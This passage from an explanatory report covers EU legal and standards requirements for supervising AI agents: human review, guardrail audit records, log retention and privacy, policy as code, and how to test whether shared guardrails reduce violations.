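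The AEPD goes further, advising controllers to consider whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, the training to judge it, and enough information and time for each decision. It also recommends a "rule of 2" as a minimum safeguard. Without human supervision, an agent should do at most two of these three things: handle untrusted input, access sensitive information and act automatically. The refund agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays out money, so it does all three. The AEPD also gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that may need human approval.

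Sending only the large refunds to a clerk would leave the small ones unsupervised, and the guidance is unclear on whether this is enough supervision. It does recommend guardrails on the arguments an agent sends to its tools and on the results the tools return.

### An example from finance

Suppose a bank's agent assesses loan applications, and a guardrail blocks any decision based on the applicant's nationality. The guardrail can check each application, but it can't show that the bank treats people fairly. If the bank approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% of equally creditworthy applicants from another, each individual refusal may still look reasonable. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) treats fairness as a property of many decisions together, unlike a finding about particular events. The bank could look for such a gap in its logs if it knows each applicant's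 group.

The GDPR also gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan may well be such a decision. If the agent proposes to approve a loan and the guardrail blocks it without anyone reviewing the case, the guardrail has in effect refused the loan, so the bank has to consider how the rule applies to the guardrail as well as the agent.

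The AI Act builds on the governance and record-keeping rules that financial firms already follow. A bank that complies with the governance rules in financial law also fulfils Article 26's general duty to monitor the system, and it keeps the agent's logs with its other regulatory records. It must also follow DORA, an EU regulation on digital resilience that has applied since January 2025 and covers technology risks, incident reports, resilience tests and outside suppliers. Nannini and colleagues note that a company selling an agent to a bank may count as one of those suppliers. A company selling a guardrail could count as one too. If a guardrail fails closed and stops the bank's agents, the bank may have to report the outage.

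### What a certificate proves

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, doesn't establish that an organisation complies with the AI Act. Under the Act, once the EU's Official Journal lists a "harmonised" European standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the duties it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have this status. Nannini and colleagues add that it deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act deals with risks to people outside it. A separate European standard, prEN 18286, is meant to fill this gap.

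The European standards bodies missed their original August 2025 deadline for the harmonised standards, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Commission describes such standards as voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which describes the processes and outcomes organisations should aim for. Janssen points out that neither the framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 specifies what a runtime record must contain to establish a legal fact. A shop could therefore follow both and still be unable to explain why it refused a refund. NIST also launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026.

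### What an audit record must hold

Suppose the customer whose refund was refused on day 20 complains eight months later. To investigate, the shop needs a record like this one.

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Refund $60 on order 4417 | What the agent tried to do |
| Facts used | Delivered May 1, according to the order system; request made May 21 | Whether the guardrail had the right information |
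| Policy version | Refund policy 12 | Which rules applied that day |
| Verdict | Block | What the guardrail did |
| Reason | More than 14 days since delivery | Whether it applied the rule correctly |
| Override | None | Whether anyone changed the outcome, and with what authority |

If the shop changes its limit to 30 days in June, the block in May will look like a malfunction unless its record includes the policy version. The shop should also record the calls that the guardrail allows, because a log of blocks doesn't include calls that it should have blocked but didn't.

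The reason given for a fixed rule's verdict is the condition that matched, but a judge's reason is text written by a model and may not reflect what produced the verdict. To investigate a judge's mistake, the shop also needs the judge's input and model version. Nannini and colleagues recommend regularly saving snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, so that a reviewer can tell a lasting change in the agent's behaviour from ordinary variation.

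Overrides can reveal bad rules. The law firm DLA Piper recommends analysing them and using any patterns to update the rules. If supervisors keep reversing the agent's refusals to refund faulty goods after day 14, somebody should check the 14-day limit. But an "approved by supervisor" entry is weak evidence of review if the same supervisor approved 300 refunds in that hour. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carried out. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require records of these things, so the paper's argument depends on a broad reading of "traceability".

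Even a detailed log may not be enough to settle a legal question. In Janssen's example, a company has one agent that can read confidential documents about a deal and another that can send messages to a trading desk. Each action is permitted, but the company may have broken the law if information from the documents reached the traders. A plain log shows that a document was read and a message was sent. To establish whether information leaked, the record also has to identify the document as confidential and show whether the message drew on it. Google DeepMind's Tether, which makes labels follow data as it moves, records this kind of link for files.

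Making the log tamper-evident doesn't help, because it only proves that nobody altered the record. Janssen's argument is hard to dispute, since nobody can recover a fact that the log doesn't contain. It is still uncertain how often this matters in practice. Janssen plans to give the same cases to three panels of experts, one with plain logs, one with logs that also trace the flow of data, and one with fully labelled records, but the July report has no results yet.

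### The privacy cost of logging

An audit log can create a privacy risk because it contains the data it is meant to protect. If the shop's agent made 10,000 tool calls a day, six months of logs would hold about 1.8 million records of people's purchases and complaints. The AEPD warns that logs may contain data about customers, employees who use an agent, and even people whose data the organisation had no reason to process. Over time, the logs can amount to a profile of an employee. The organisation must also be able to find a person's data in its logs if that person exercises the right to see or delete it.

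The AEPD recommends logging only what is essential, replacing names with codes and setting expiry dates. It also suggests that shared components, such as a language model that serves several processes, record where a request came from but not its content. Each process can then keep its own log of the content, which avoids storing the content twice.

Logging less makes verdicts harder to check. If a judge model classifies "go on then" as a customer's consent and the shop deletes the conversation, nobody can later tell whether the classification was correct. One compromise is to keep the full text for a short time and the verdict for longer, with exceptions for disputed cases. For high-risk systems, the Act requires deployers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless data protection law requires otherwise.

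### Should companies turn the law into code?

Policy as code means writing rules in a form that software can evaluate, such as Cedar policies. *Machine-readable governance*, published in September 2026 by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, announces a project to test this approach on both regulations and companies' own rules. The ODI is concerned about "purpose drift", in which an organisation collects data for one purpose and ends up using it for another. An agent can read a file, query a database and write code within seconds, so a check when the data is used may work better than a written procedure.

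For example, the shop could label customers' addresses as available for deliveries but not for marketing. A policy engine could then refuse a marketing agent's request for them. Misuse would be harder to prevent with an agent that does both jobs, because it could request an address for a delivery and then use it for marketing. The ODI plans to find out how well existing vocabularies for permissions and purposes handle realistic cases. So far it has only set out questions, including whether static rules are still suitable for agents at all.

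A common objection is that turning law into coded rules loses the judgement needed to apply it. Article 14, for instance, requires oversight measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", which no formula defines. Under consumer law, a refund for a cracked kettle may depend on whether it arrived that way or the customer dropped it. A coded rule can only check a field marked "faulty", and somebody still has to decide what to enter there.

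The objection is right that code can't make this decision. Whoever fills in the field or writes the rule still has to make it. As with any shared policy, one misreading of the law then affects every customer, but a lawyer can correct it more easily than the habits of 50 clerks.

Companies should therefore code the parts of the law that depend on definite facts, such as dates and amounts, and send doubtful cases to people. Nannini and colleagues similarly distinguish permission, which software can refuse, from authority, which requires the right person to exercise informed judgement before an important action. They propose labelling each type of action with the laws that apply to it and increasing human oversight when live information, such as a credit score close to the cut-off, suggests a higher risk. In April 2026, they wrote that no existing system did this.

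### Do shared policies reduce violations in practice?

There is little evidence on whether guardrails make an organisation compliant, apart from vendors' statements about their own products. Microsoft says its compliance dashboard confirms that controls are "assigned, in place, and holding", but this describes the product's purpose and doesn't measure its effect on violations.

Research on related questions doesn't fill the gap. The tests of LeanGuard and PolicyGym counted violations in simulations, and Uber's production figures measure errors on individual messages. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Nannini and colleagues cite, covers 30 deployed products and found that fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. These figures describe what developers publish, not how often agents break their deployers' rules.

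A company with many teams could run its own test of a shared policy by introducing it in a random half of them first. Reviewers would have to examine a random sample of completed actions from both groups without knowing which group each came from. Counting blocks wouldn't be enough, because teams without the policy would have none, however badly their agents behaved. If 1% of actions were violations and the policy halved that rate, reviewers would need about 4,700 actions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if violations clustered in a few teams. They would also have to include refusals in the sample and judge each case against the law as well as the company's rules. Otherwise the study would count turning away the customer on day 20 as a success.
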